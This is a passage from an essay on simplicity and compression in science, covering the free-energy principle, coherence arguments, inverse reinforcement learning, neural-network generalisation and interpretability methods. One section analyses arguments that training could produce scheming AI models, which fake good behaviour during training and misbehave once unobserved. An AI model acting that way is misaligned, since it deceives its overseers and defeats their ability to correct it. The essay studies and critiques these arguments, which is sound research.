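The epiplexity of the data is the length of that program, and it measures how much structure the observer can extract. The rest of the total, the time-bounded entropy, measures what still looks random to that observer. Both can grow when someone performs a calculation. This doesn't contradict Shannon's theorems, because they place no limit on the observer's computing time.

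One test used cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify the rule. Finzi and colleagues ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained neural networks to predict the final row from the first. They measured the information in 100 million cells of output.

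Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. After 48 steps the row is the starting row shifted by 48 places. The networks learned this quickly, and both entropy and epiplexity were low. Under rule 30 the networks made no progress, so entropy was as high as possible and epiplexity was near zero. Under rule 54 they kept improving as they got more computing power, and epiplexity was high. All three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, but only rule 54 produced much that a limited observer could learn.

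In another test, networks had to predict the result of four steps of rule 30 on 32 cells, with up to five of the starting cells hidden. Five hidden cells allow 2⁵ = 32 possible starting rows. The networks eventually predicted as well as possible, with an average penalty equal to the number of hidden bits, but the computing power they needed grew exponentially with that number, and the epiplexity also grew. To predict well, a network had to infer which starting rows were consistent with the cells already given, although the program that generated the data never did this.

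None of this adds facts that the rule didn't already determine. In another experiment with rule 54, networks with enough computing power could work through the intermediate steps instead of predicting the last row directly. The epiplexity then dropped abruptly, because the best program was once again a short one that applied the rule. The weaker networks had learned shortcuts for observers without enough computing power for the full calculation.

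High epiplexity doesn't guarantee that what an observer learns will be useful. In one comparison, networks were given chess games with the final position either before or after the moves. Putting the position first gave higher epiplexity. The networks given that order later did better at judging which side was ahead, but equally well at chess puzzles.

### The free-energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed a single principle for perception, action and much of biology. To stay alive, an animal must remain within a narrow range of conditions, so it must avoid sensations that would be very improbable for an animal of its kind. It cannot calculate these probabilities directly. According to the free-energy principle, it behaves as if it were minimising a quantity that is never smaller than the improbability:

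free energy = −log *P*(sensation) + (distance between its beliefs and those that Bayes's theorem would give).

Suppose a mouse hears a rustle. Before the sound, it assigned a probability of 1/4 to a fox and 3/4 to the wind. A fox would make the sound with probability 3/4 and the wind with probability 1/4. The probability of a rustle is then 3/8, so the first term is 1.42 bits. If the mouse does not change its beliefs, the second term adds 0.19 bits. If it updates them by Bayes's theorem, it considers a fox and the wind equally likely, and the second term is zero. It can also act, for example by moving somewhere quieter, which makes further rustles less likely.

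The free energy principle uses one formula to describe perception and action as ways of minimising surprise. But what counts as surprising depends on what the animal expects, and a theorist can often choose those expectations to fit its behaviour. Critics asked why animals don't sit in a dark room, where nothing surprising happens. Defenders answered that most animals don't expect to live in the dark, so staying there would surprise them. That may be true, but if an animal did stay, a theorist could say that it expected darkness. Unless the theorist specifies the expectations in advance, the principle rules out neither behaviour.

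In *Unification by Fiat* (2020), Piotr Litwin and Marcin Miłkowski make a similar complaint about predictive processing, a closely related theory in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its errors. They argue that models published under this name don't share one set of principles and sometimes contradict the theory's official ones. Many of the models only redescribe known phenomena, and researchers have seldom tested them against rivals. The number of models therefore doesn't show that the theory has unified anything.

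In *The Math Is Not the Territory* (2021), Mel Andrews thinks that many critics of the free-energy principle misunderstand what it is. Andrews considers the principle only a mathematical structure, distinct from the claims scientists make when they apply it. On this view, only particular models built with the principle can be true or false, so asking for an experiment that could refute the principle itself is a category mistake, as it would be for calculus.

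Andrews's defence of using the principle is good, but it makes the principle a framework, which successful predictions can't support. Someone who accepts this defence can't also present the principle as a discovery about how brains work.

Later critics questioned how widely even the mathematics applies. Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues argued in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022) that some authors confuse a convenient boundary between the variables in a model with a real boundary between an organism and its surroundings. In the same year, Miguel Aguilera and colleagues examined the principle in some of the simplest systems it should apply to. They found that only a very narrow range of these systems meet its conditions, and that living things are unlikely to meet them. If so, the mathematical claim that the principle covers everything that persists is false rather than trivially true.

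Friston and others have also tested specific models. In 2023 Takuya Isomura and colleagues grew networks of rat neurons in a dish and stimulated them with mixtures of two hidden signals. The neurons came to respond selectively to one signal or the other, and a model based on free energy predicted how the connections between them would change. The neurons could have behaved differently, so the experiment tested the model. The result supports the model of those neurons, including the extra assumptions needed to build it, but not the claim that the free energy principle applies to every living thing.

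### Why a restatement feels like a discovery

A good restatement makes a subject easier to think about, and people can easily mistake that improvement for new knowledge about the world. Some people whom chatbots persuaded that they had made a breakthrough made this mistake. Psychologists have found several preferences that could contribute to it.

In 2007 Tania Lombrozo asked people to diagnose imaginary aliens that had two symptoms. One disease caused both symptoms, while two other diseases caused one each. People preferred the single disease when they had no other information. Lombrozo then told them how common the diseases were, and in some cases an alien was more likely to have both of the other diseases than the single one. For example, if 2% of aliens have the single disease and 20% have each of the others, and the others occur independently, then 4% have both, so the two-disease diagnosis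 is twice as likely.

Lombrozo found that people needed disproportionate evidence before they would give up the simpler diagnosis, as if they had assumed from the start that it was more likely. Someone who begins with odds of four to one in its favour, for instance, will keep it until the frequencies favour the alternative by more than four to one. People who chose a simple but unlikely diagnosis also tended to overestimate afterwards how common that disease was. But people could overcome the preference when the information clearly and directly favoured the diagnosis of two diseases. Assuming that the simpler diagnosis is more likely isn't always a mistake, since having two rare diseases is usually less likely than having one, but the participants had figures that should have replaced that assumption.

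In 2016, Emily Hopkins, Deena Weisberg and Jordan Taylor studied another reason people find explanations appealing. They asked people to rate good and circular explanations of findings from several sciences. Some of the explanations also contained logically irrelevant information about smaller parts or more fundamental processes, such as brain activity in an explanation of behaviour. People rated these explanations as better, and not only when the extra information concerned the brain. The extra information made the explanations longer, so the attraction was not brevity. People apparently liked the connection to a deeper level.

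Zachary Wojtowicz and Simon DeDeo proposed a mathematical account of such preferences in *From Probability to Consilience* (2020), a theoretical paper. They split the support that facts give to an explanation into how well the explanation accounts for each fact separately and how strongly it links them. For two facts, they measure the link with Myrvold's *I*(*A*, *B* | *h*) and add it to the logarithms of the two separate probabilities.

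An ideal reasoner weights all three terms equally, but Wojtowicz and DeDeo suggest that people drawn to conspiracy theories give too much weight to the last.

Suppose a secret plot would make each of two events happen with probability 1/16, but always together. The sum for the plot is −4 − 4 + 4 = −4 bits, where the +4 is for the link between the events. If the events are unrelated and each has probability 1/2, the sum is −1 − 1 + 0 = −2 bits, so the evidence favours the unrelated events by a factor of four. Someone who counts the link twice gets 0 bits for the plot and still −2 for the alternative, and so favours the plot by a factor of four. This person is right about the facts and about how well the plot would connect them, but has added the second increase that van Fraassen warned against.

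## Do compact arguments about AI alignment say anything testable?

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems do what people want. Researchers often argue about systems that nobody has built yet, so they have few observations to check their arguments against and rely heavily on short general principles. Three influential principles are that a capable agent maximises a utility function, that the simplest account of people's behaviour reveals what they want, and that training favours simple functions. How much each one rules out depends on assumptions that people often leave unstated.

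### Does a capable agent maximise a utility function?

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy a few axioms chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. The axioms rule out circular preferences. Suppose a woman with such preferences will pay a penny to swap coffee for tea, another to swap tea for juice, and a third to swap juice for coffee. After three trades she has her coffee back and is three pennies poorer.

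Some alignment researchers concluded that a very capable AI system would maximise a utility function, since otherwise people could exploit it in this way. They added that the system would be dangerous if its function differed even slightly from what people want. In 2018 the researcher Rohin Shah objected that any behaviour whatsoever maximises some utility function. Take any agent, write *h*\* for the entire history it produces, and define

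*U*(*h*) = 1 if *h* = *h*\*, and *U*(*h*) = 0 otherwise.

Any agent perfectly maximises the utility function that gives 1 to its actual history and 0 to every other. For example, a robot that twitches left or right three times has 2³ = 8 possible histories, and if it twitches left, right, right, it maximises the function that gives 1 to that history. No series of twitches could contradict the claim that the robot maximises some utility function. The description also isn't shorter than the behaviour, because specifying one of the eight functions takes three bits, the same as recording the twitches. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound and notes that every object in the universe maximises a function of this kind, but holds that the argument misses a connection between coherence and goals.

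The claim regains content if utility may depend only on the final state of the world, not on how it came about. Write *u*(coffee, 10) for the value the woman gives to having coffee and ten pennies. Her three trades require

*u*(coffee, 10) < *u*(tea, 9) < *u*(juice, 8) < *u*(coffee, 7).

She must therefore value coffee and seven pennies more than coffee and ten. If she always prefers more money, no function *u* permits these trades. This assumption is necessary, because a function that gives higher values to states with less money would permit them. The state must also leave out any complete record of the past, because otherwise a function of states could do everything that a function of histories can.

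Shah agreed that the theorem is more interesting for functions of this kind, but saw no reason to assume that an AI system would have one. These functions can't express everything people care about, such as whether someone kept a promise, which depends on what they said earlier.

Defenders of coherence arguments reply that training pushes AI systems towards coherence. Developers train systems on long tasks and grade the results, and a system that keeps undoing its own work wastes resources and gets worse grades. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* also argues for a tendency of this kind. Researchers can test such claims by offering systems series of trades that would leave them worse off and counting how many they accept. If grading by results makes systems coherent, those with more of this training should accept fewer. But this prediction comes from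 a claim about training that isn't part of the theorem.

Thornley (2023) points out in *There are no coherence theorems* that the theorems cited as coherence theorems derive a utility function from axioms and don't mention exploitation. Showing that people can exploit anyone who violates an axiom takes a separate argument, which is easier to make for some axioms than others. Suppose a man can't rank a job in Paris against one in Rome, and a small change in salary wouldn't settle it. He might swap the Paris job for the Rome job, then swap the Rome job for the Paris job at lower pay. He can avoid this loss without ranking the two jobs if he refuses any option that is worse than one he has already given up.

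Another way to restore content is to require a utility function much shorter than a list of the behaviour it explains. "She is trying to win at chess" is short, yet it rules out most of the moves a player could make. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell wrote an early paper on inferring goals from behaviour in 2000. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that they thought goals often describe behaviour more concisely than a list of actions does. This requirement works less well for people who make mistakes.

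### Can the simplest account of behaviour reveal what people want?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a person's reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, from their behaviour. Alignment researchers study it because people find it hard to write down everything they want. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes the student acted rationally might conclude that the student wanted to lose sleep over a deadline and then miss it. More plausibly, the student underestimated the work. The observer therefore has to infer both the reward function *R* and the planner *p*, the rule by which the student turns rewards into behaviour, including mistakes.

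Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer could find the right pair by choosing the simplest one that fits. Take someone who always chooses tea over coffee. At least three accounts fit:

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Predicted choice | What a helper should bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
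| Rational: chooses the higher reward | 1 | −1 | tea | tea |
| Anti-rational: chooses the lower reward | −1 | 1 | tea | coffee |
| Indifferent: chooses tea whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | tea | either |

These all describe the same behaviour in different words, so no choice between tea and coffee could be evidence for one over the others. But a person or machine that wants to help would act in opposite ways depending on which one it accepted.

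Their lengths hardly differ either. To turn the rational account into the anti-rational one, a programmer reverses the signs of the rewards and the planner's way of choosing, which takes only a few extra bits. For the indifferent planner, let *K* be the length of the shortest program for something, and π the person's behaviour in every situation. A programmer who has any planner and reward function that produce π can get π by running them, so

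*K*(π) ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *c*₁.

A programmer who has π can turn it into an indifferent planner by adding an instruction to ignore the rewards, so

*K*(indifferent planner, 0) ≤ *K*(π) + *c*₂ ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *c*₁ + *c*₂.

In any reasonable programming language, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are small. Since the result holds for every pair that fits, the indifferent planner is within a few bits of the simplest account, however complicated the person is. The same reasoning applies to a planner that always chooses the action with the largest immediate reward, paired with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. That reward function is Shah's construction applied to one action at a time.

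More observations wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Counting a program's running time as well as its length wouldn't help either, since the indifferent planner takes about as long to run as π does.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any account people would find reasonable is longer than these, because it would have to specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is irrational, so an account has to include judgements that the behaviour doesn't settle.

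The conjecture is the weaker part of the argument. A correct account of someone's desires and mistakes could be very long and still be the shortest way to generate what they do. Similar reasoning would also seem to show that simplicity can't identify physical laws, since a physicist could put the whole history of the universe into its initial conditions and propose laws that change nothing. Yet physicists still use simplicity to find laws. But even if the conjecture is false, simplicity can't distinguish the right account from its reversal. Physicists can often tolerate such ties because they mainly need predictions, and the tied accounts predict the same observations. A helper needs the reward function itself. *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, a follow-up to the paper, makes this point by distinguishing between attributing preferences to people to predict their behavior and attributing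 preferences to them to satisfy those preferences.

Evidence from inside a person could distinguish between explanations that fit their behaviour equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob is playing very confidently, and she decides to call. She may want money, and call because she estimates from her cards that her chance of winning is above 50%. Or she may want to please Bob by losing, and call because she estimates from his behaviour that her chance of winning is below 50%. Anyone who could read the algorithm she follows could tell which she wanted, provided they knew that the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really was her estimate of that chance.

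Later researchers have tried adding assumptions about the planner. Shah and colleagues assumed that people plan in the same way across similar tasks. This doesn't rule out the anti-rational account, since someone could be anti-rational in all of them, so they added one of two further assumptions: either that people are close to optimal, or that the observer already knows what they want in some of the tasks. They then trained neural networks to learn how simulated agents with known biases, such as overconfidence and short-sightedness, planned their moves around a grid. Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the networks planned imprecisely, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit.

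How much an observer can learn about an agent's reward function from its behaviour depends on the planner one assumes. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) determined which reward functions fit an agent's behaviour under the standard models, and which errors in those models lead to wrong conclusions. People tend to be less patient about the near future than the standard models allow. Many would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, but some switch to the $100 when the 30 days are up. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), Skalse and Abate proved that the behaviour of such agents generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the best policy.

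*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that under certain conditions small errors in the model of a person cause only small errors in the inferred rewards. Improving the models is therefore worthwhile, but observers still need a reason to start with a roughly rational planner rather than its reversal, and they can't get that reason from behaviour alone.

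### Why do neural networks work on new data?

Developers train a neural network by adjusting its connection weights to reduce its errors on examples. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave training images random labels and found that networks could fit them almost perfectly, as Sterkenburg and colleagues recount. Nobody can predict random labels for new images. So the networks that fitted the correct labels and did well on new images could have fitted the same examples in ways that would have failed on new images. The common explanation for their success is that training favours simple functions among those that fit the examples.

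Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that a very flexible model with a mild preference for simple solutions behaves in just this way, and reproduces the effect with linear models. Mingard and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, argue that networks have a built-in bias towards functions with short descriptions. Both appeal to theorems that go back to David McAllester in the 1990s. The simplest can be derived in a few lines. Before seeing any data, someone gives each function *h* a probability *P*(*h*). A function that is wrong on a share *ε* of new cases gets *m* random examples all right with a probability of at most *e*^(−*εm*). Allowing for every function at once, with probability at least 1 − *δ* any function that fits all the examples has

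error on new cases ≤ [ln(1/*P*(*h*)) + ln(1/*δ*)] / *m*.

Suppose there are 50,000 examples with yes-or-no labels, and *δ* is 5%. If the network computes a function with probability 2^(−5,000), its error on new cases is at most about 7%. If the labels are random, any function that fits them all will almost certainly have a probability of about 2^(−50,000) or less. The upper limit on its error is then at least 69%, which is worse than guessing.

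Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem links an individual network's simplicity to success on new data. They reply that the link in McAllester's kind of theorem depends on *P*. The proof works for any *P* chosen in advance, including one that gives high probabilities to functions with long descriptions. The limit is useful only if some function that *P* favours fits the data, which depends on where the data came from.

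This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the theorem as a proof that simpler models predict better. But the simplicity explanation that Wilson and Mingard and colleagues give still makes two claims that researchers can test by experiment. The first is that training favours functions with a certain property, and the second is that such functions fit the data people care about. The second claim is false for random labels. The explanation is weakest when it is extended from these findings to a general rule that simplicity is good. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite work by Damien Teney and others who found that the bias of standard networks suits images better than data in tables. Such results could refute a theory that specifies which property training favours and for which data that property helps.

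Philosophers and physicists also disagree about an older version of the problem. Daniel Herrmann, one of Sterkenburg's co-authors, argued that learning theory would justify equally efficient algorithms that favour the most complex hypotheses. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that Herrmann left out parts of the definition that exclude such algorithms. But they defend the simplicity rule only as a practical basis for algorithms, not as a reason to believe simple hypotheses.

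### Does simplicity predict what a model will want?

Researchers have used the same premise to forecast the goals of future AI systems. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* examines an argument that training will produce a schemer, a model that behaves well during training because it expects this to help it gain power later. According to the argument, almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, whereas a model that isn't a schemer needs a more specific goal to do well in training. Schemers can therefore have simpler goals, which would make training more likely to produce them if it favours simplicity.

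Carlsmith tried to estimate how much simpler a schemer's goal could be than honesty. A model with a trillion parameters might use 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, or a million parameters each. A schemer whose goal took one parameter would save less than a million, about a millionth of the total. But a schemer also has to understand honesty to fake it, so it saves only on marking which concept is its goal. If the model has 2^50 concepts, a 50-bit label can pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, the saving is at most about 50 parameters, or one in twenty billion.

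Whether 50 bits is a small advantage depends on how strongly training favours simplicity. In Solomonoff's method of prediction, each extra bit halves a program's weight, so 50 extra bits would reduce it by a factor of about 10^15. As a share of the network's capacity, 50 bits is negligible. The premise that training favours simple functions is compatible with both answers.

Carlsmith also derived a more specific prediction: if training favours simple goals very strongly, and its route to them doesn't matter, a schemer should end up with one of the simplest possible goals, regardless of its training. For example, developers might train a model to collect gold coins and get one whose goal is to maximise hydrogen. Carlsmith doubts this would happen. A defender of the simplicity argument could reply that concepts used in training become simpler for the model to adopt as goals, but this would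 also make the intended goal simpler and so weaken the case for scheming.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack both the simplicity argument and a related counting argument, that schemers are likely because there are more possible schemers than non-schemers. They compare the counting argument with an argument that networks can't learn to add. There are 100 million pairs of numbers up to four digits long, and 19,999 possible sums. A network trained on 992 of these problems could give any of 19,999 answers to each of the other 99,999,008, and almost all of these combinations of answers get nearly every sum wrong. Yet networks trained on those 992 examples do learn to add, so training doesn't pick at random from all the functions that fit the examples.

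They observe that if a hypothesis is "simple" when it has a short description in an efficient language, meaning one that gives likely hypotheses short codes, then "simple" just means "likely". Nobody can then use an intuition about simplicity to show that schemers are likely. Carlsmith had warned against the same confusion. In a town with a thousand equally suspicious residents, "the murderer is a man" is more probable than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", but calling the first claim simpler gives no further reason to believe it.

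Belrose and Pope then use evidence about what training favours to argue against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs do, but a schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically on noticing a subtle sign that it could now misbehave without being caught. The two sides reach opposite forecasts from similar premises because one measures the simplicity of a model's goal and the other measures the smoothness of its behaviour. Neither measure is obviously the right one, and a model could have a simple goal but still need complicated behaviour to pursue it.

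Some defenders of the counting argument later replied that one should count algorithms instead of functions. A function with a short program also has many longer programs that compute it, so counting algorithms favours addition over arbitrary answers. Sceptics responded that there may be no fact about which algorithm a network implements. If so, the count depends on how someone chooses to describe the network, as description length does.

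A better theory of generalisation would not settle this dispute by itself. The theorems that Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss concern new cases from the same source as the training examples, and a schemer would do well on those too. It would behave differently from an honest model only when it detected an opportunity that training had not provided. A forecast about scheming therefore needs a claim about which models training favours among those that perform equally well on every case from that source.

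## When does a compact account of a neural network describe how it works?

An honest model and a scheming one could give the same answers on every ordinary test yet work differently inside, which is one reason interpretability researchers study a network's internal activity. When a language model reads a word, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, often thousands long, called activations. People can't read such lists, so researchers compress them. Some look for features, which are concepts the network seems to represent, such as "legal language". Others look for a short algorithm that would produce the network's answers. Either kind of account can be short and accurate yet describe only the network's input text or its answers.

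### Orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to predict the motion of planets, the problem that Kepler and Newton had worked on. They simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each and turned the planets' positions into sequences. The network was a transformer, the kind behind most language models, with 109 million adjustable weights, and it learned to predict the next position. On systems it had never seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

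The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an exact ellipse that could be predicted from Kepler's laws alone. Accurate predictions therefore couldn't show whether the network had found anything like Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues instead used a method they call an inductive bias probe to examine how the network generalised from a little new data.

One of the simpler experiments with the probe uses a walker who moves left or right along a row of five squares or stays put. A walker who starts on the first square and goes right, right, left ends up on the second square, as does one who goes right once. The researchers label each square 0 or 1 at random and train the network a little further on 100 walks with their labels. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels. A network that keeps track of the square should give the same label to any two walks that end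 in the same place, and should often give different labels to walks that end in different places. The researchers score each tendency, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

A transformer trained on such walks always proposed a legal next move, but scored only 0.48 for treating the same square consistently and 0.68 for telling different squares apart. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92 on the same measures.

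For planets, Newton's description of a system takes the place of the squares: the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small data sets whose outputs were simple functions of these quantities, and trained a separate copy of the network on each. They compared the copies with an "oracle", a simple model that received Newton's quantities directly. The network often gave similar outputs for systems very different in Newton's terms, and different outputs for systems nearly the same.

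They also trained the network to output the force on each planet, which under Newton's law is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*². With the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system, its predictions for the remaining points were poor. The researchers then used 10,000 simulated systems and ran a program that searches for the formula that best fits the network's predictions. They did this for five samples and got five formulas, none of them Newton's. One was

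*F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)).

Three of the five formulas did not contain the distance *r*, so the gravitational force they give would be the same at every distance. When the oracle made the predictions, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples.

One objection to this comparison is that the oracle was told the planet's mass, which a path doesn't reveal. A light planet and a heavier one can follow the same path round a much larger sun. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by giving the network two known forces from every system they tested it on. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably. For that network, the search returned *F* ∝ *m*₁/*e*^*r*, which is also wrong.

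Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the search could choose among many formulas, and a formula fitted to poor predictions partly describes their errors. But if the network had used one compact law for forces, the search should have returned similar formulas each time.

A low score on the probe also doesn't mean that a network has learned nothing useful. In the game Othello, a transformer trained on game records scored no better on the probe than an untrained one. But after further training to judge which player had more pieces, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the untrained network. The transformer trained on game records confused two different boards more often when they allowed the same legal moves. Predicting legal moves doesn't require information about the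 whole board, so the network could compress the game more than a person who needed to know where the pieces were.

Researchers can use the probe to test only for a structure they have already specified. Vafa and colleagues could look for Newton's law because they knew it, but nobody has a comparable law for most of what a language model does.

### Features in a network that has learned nothing

Researchers who don't know what to look for often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into parts. It approximates an activation *x* as a sum,

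*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₙ*d*ₙ,

where *d*₁ to *d*ₙ are fixed patterns, or features, and the numbers *z*₁ to *z*ₙ specify how strongly each is present. There are usually many more features than numbers in the activation, but almost all of the *z*'s are zero for any given word. To interpret a feature, a language model reads the passages where it is strongest and writes a short explanation, such as "names of weekdays". Another test then measures how well someone could use the explanation to predict where the feature is active.

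In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to networks that had learned nothing. They replaced the weights of the Pythia models, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, with random numbers of similar size. They trained autoencoders on both the original and the random networks, sampled 100 features from each, and had a language model explain them. To score an explanation, they gave it to a language model along with passages in which certain words were marked, and asked which passages had the right words marked for that feature.

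In many settings, explanations for the random networks scored about as well as explanations for the trained ones. A control experiment showed that the test didn't give high scores to everything. Heap and colleagues fed a trained network a new random vector each time a word appeared, so that no word had a stable representation, and the scores fell almost to the level of guessing.

Part of the reason may be that random weights preserve patterns in the text. Suppose an input is *x* = *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the features and *z* contains mostly zeros. Multiplying by a matrix of random weights *W* gives

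*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*.

The features have changed from *D* to *WD*, but *z* is the same, so an autoencoder can still find which features are active. Real networks also contain steps other than simple multiplication. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that these steps preserve sparse patterns or create them, but did not settle which effect matters more.

An explanation such as "active on the word Tuesday" can therefore be accurate. It also has empirical content, since the feature might turn out to be active on other words. But the explanation is about the text, much as the stenographer's shorthand was about Brahe's notation.

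Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they counted the distinct words that activate each feature. Features in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while those in the random networks still responded to only one word or a few. The explanation scores also separated trained from random networks better in the smallest models, and an earlier study of one-layer networks had found a clear gap. So autoencoders may still find something that trained networks have learned, but a high average score is poor evidence that they have.

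The features also leave out part of what the network does. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when researchers replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's approximation, the language model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He thought many people had missed this because papers report the drop in performance on a scale that makes it look small. Lowering a model's average prediction penalty from 2.0 to 1.5 is much harder than lowering it from 5.0 to 4.5, but both look the same on a linear scale.

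### Do researchers need a second network?

Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores them in overlapping combinations of neurons.

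Cammarata (2026), who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, himself included, misread this evidence, and that neurons are mostly understandable as they are. In a preliminary study of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of the neuron responses have one main job, 7% have two related ones, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

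Whether a neuron has one job depends on which uses count as related. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He counts this as a natural extension to a related use. He may be right, but a reader who can decide afterwards which uses are related can find one job in almost any list, much as the quinarians could always find five groups. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on thresholds for what counts as one job, and he calls the idea a working hypothesis.

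Other results from Goodfire are less open to this objection. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) recounts that the company's researchers removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model, and its prediction penalty rose by only 2.9%. The researchers also produced explanations that predict when neurons will be active. Comparing these with explanations of a random network's neurons would show how much of their success comes from the text. Success on ordinary text would not be enough, because people want interpretability partly to anticipate how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations.

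### Virtues for explanations of networks

Two research teams have explained how the same small network performs a mathematical task, and their explanations contradict each other although both looked sound. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use this case to argue that the field needs general criteria for choosing between explanations. They first require an explanation to be about the network itself, refer to real parts of it, give a chain of causes, and make predictions that could fail. They then compare the explanations that qualify by their explanatory virtues, which they take from four traditions in the philosophy of science:

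- From the Bayesian tradition they take accuracy, precision and prior plausibility. They also ask how well an explanation accounts for each observation separately and how well it links several together.
- From Thomas Kuhn they take consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, which is success on data that the explanation's author did not have.
- From Popper and the physicist David Deutsch they take falsifiability and being hard to vary.
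- From Carl Hempel they take the use of general laws.

They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important for choosing between explanations. An explanation *E* is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

log *P*(data | *E*) − *k*(*E*),

where *k*(*E*) measures its complexity. If *k*(*E*) is a length in bits, this is the two-part code with its sign reversed, so an explanation is hard to vary when no small edit would shorten the total description. Their measure of how well an explanation links observations is the one that Wojtowicz and DeDeo used for conspiracy theories.

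Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the framework to four methods:

| Method | What it does well | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping similar inputs or activations | simplifies, and makes predictions that can fail | gives no causes |
| Sparse autoencoders | reconstruct activations from few features | easy to adjust, and some features barely affect the output |
| Circuits (the parts of a network that perform a task) | give causes that researchers can test by intervening | seldom connect one task with another |
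| Compact proofs | reward both accuracy and simplicity | nobody knows how to apply them to large models |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs highest overall. Their ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and both have worked on methods they assess favourably. Ayonrinde has worked on a version of sparse autoencoders, and Jaburi on compact proofs.

The framework distinguishes three kinds of simplicity, which may rank explanations differently: how many things an explanation mentions, how many bits it takes to state, and how long the shortest program that generates it is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the field has yet to settle on a suitable measure, but they explain well why it needs one. A record of every calculation in a network is accurate and gives all the causes, yet it is as complicated as the network and explains each input separately.

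Ayonrinde and Jaburi complain that researchers usually explain one behaviour at a time instead of unifying their explanations. The explanation of induction heads is an exception. These components look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and help the model repeat what came next. Models reuse them in many tasks, so one account of them helps explain several behaviours. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a researcher who only lists a model's features to a biologist who names every beetle in an ecosystem without studying how the species evolved or interact.

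They go further and call the virtues reliable indicators of truth, but their example for simplicity is weak. They contrast Ptolemy's epicycles with a "Copernican" system in which planets move in ellipses, but Kepler introduced the ellipses, and Copernicus's own system was about as complicated as Ptolemy's. Virtues that involve new data, such as fruitfulness, are more plausible indicators of truth than simplicity or unity alone. An interpretability researcher can also test a unified account more easily than an astronomer could, by altering a shared component and observing whether all the behaviours it supposedly explains change.

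### Three ways to measure the length of an explanation

In 2024 researchers made three proposals for putting a number on the quality of an explanation of a network.

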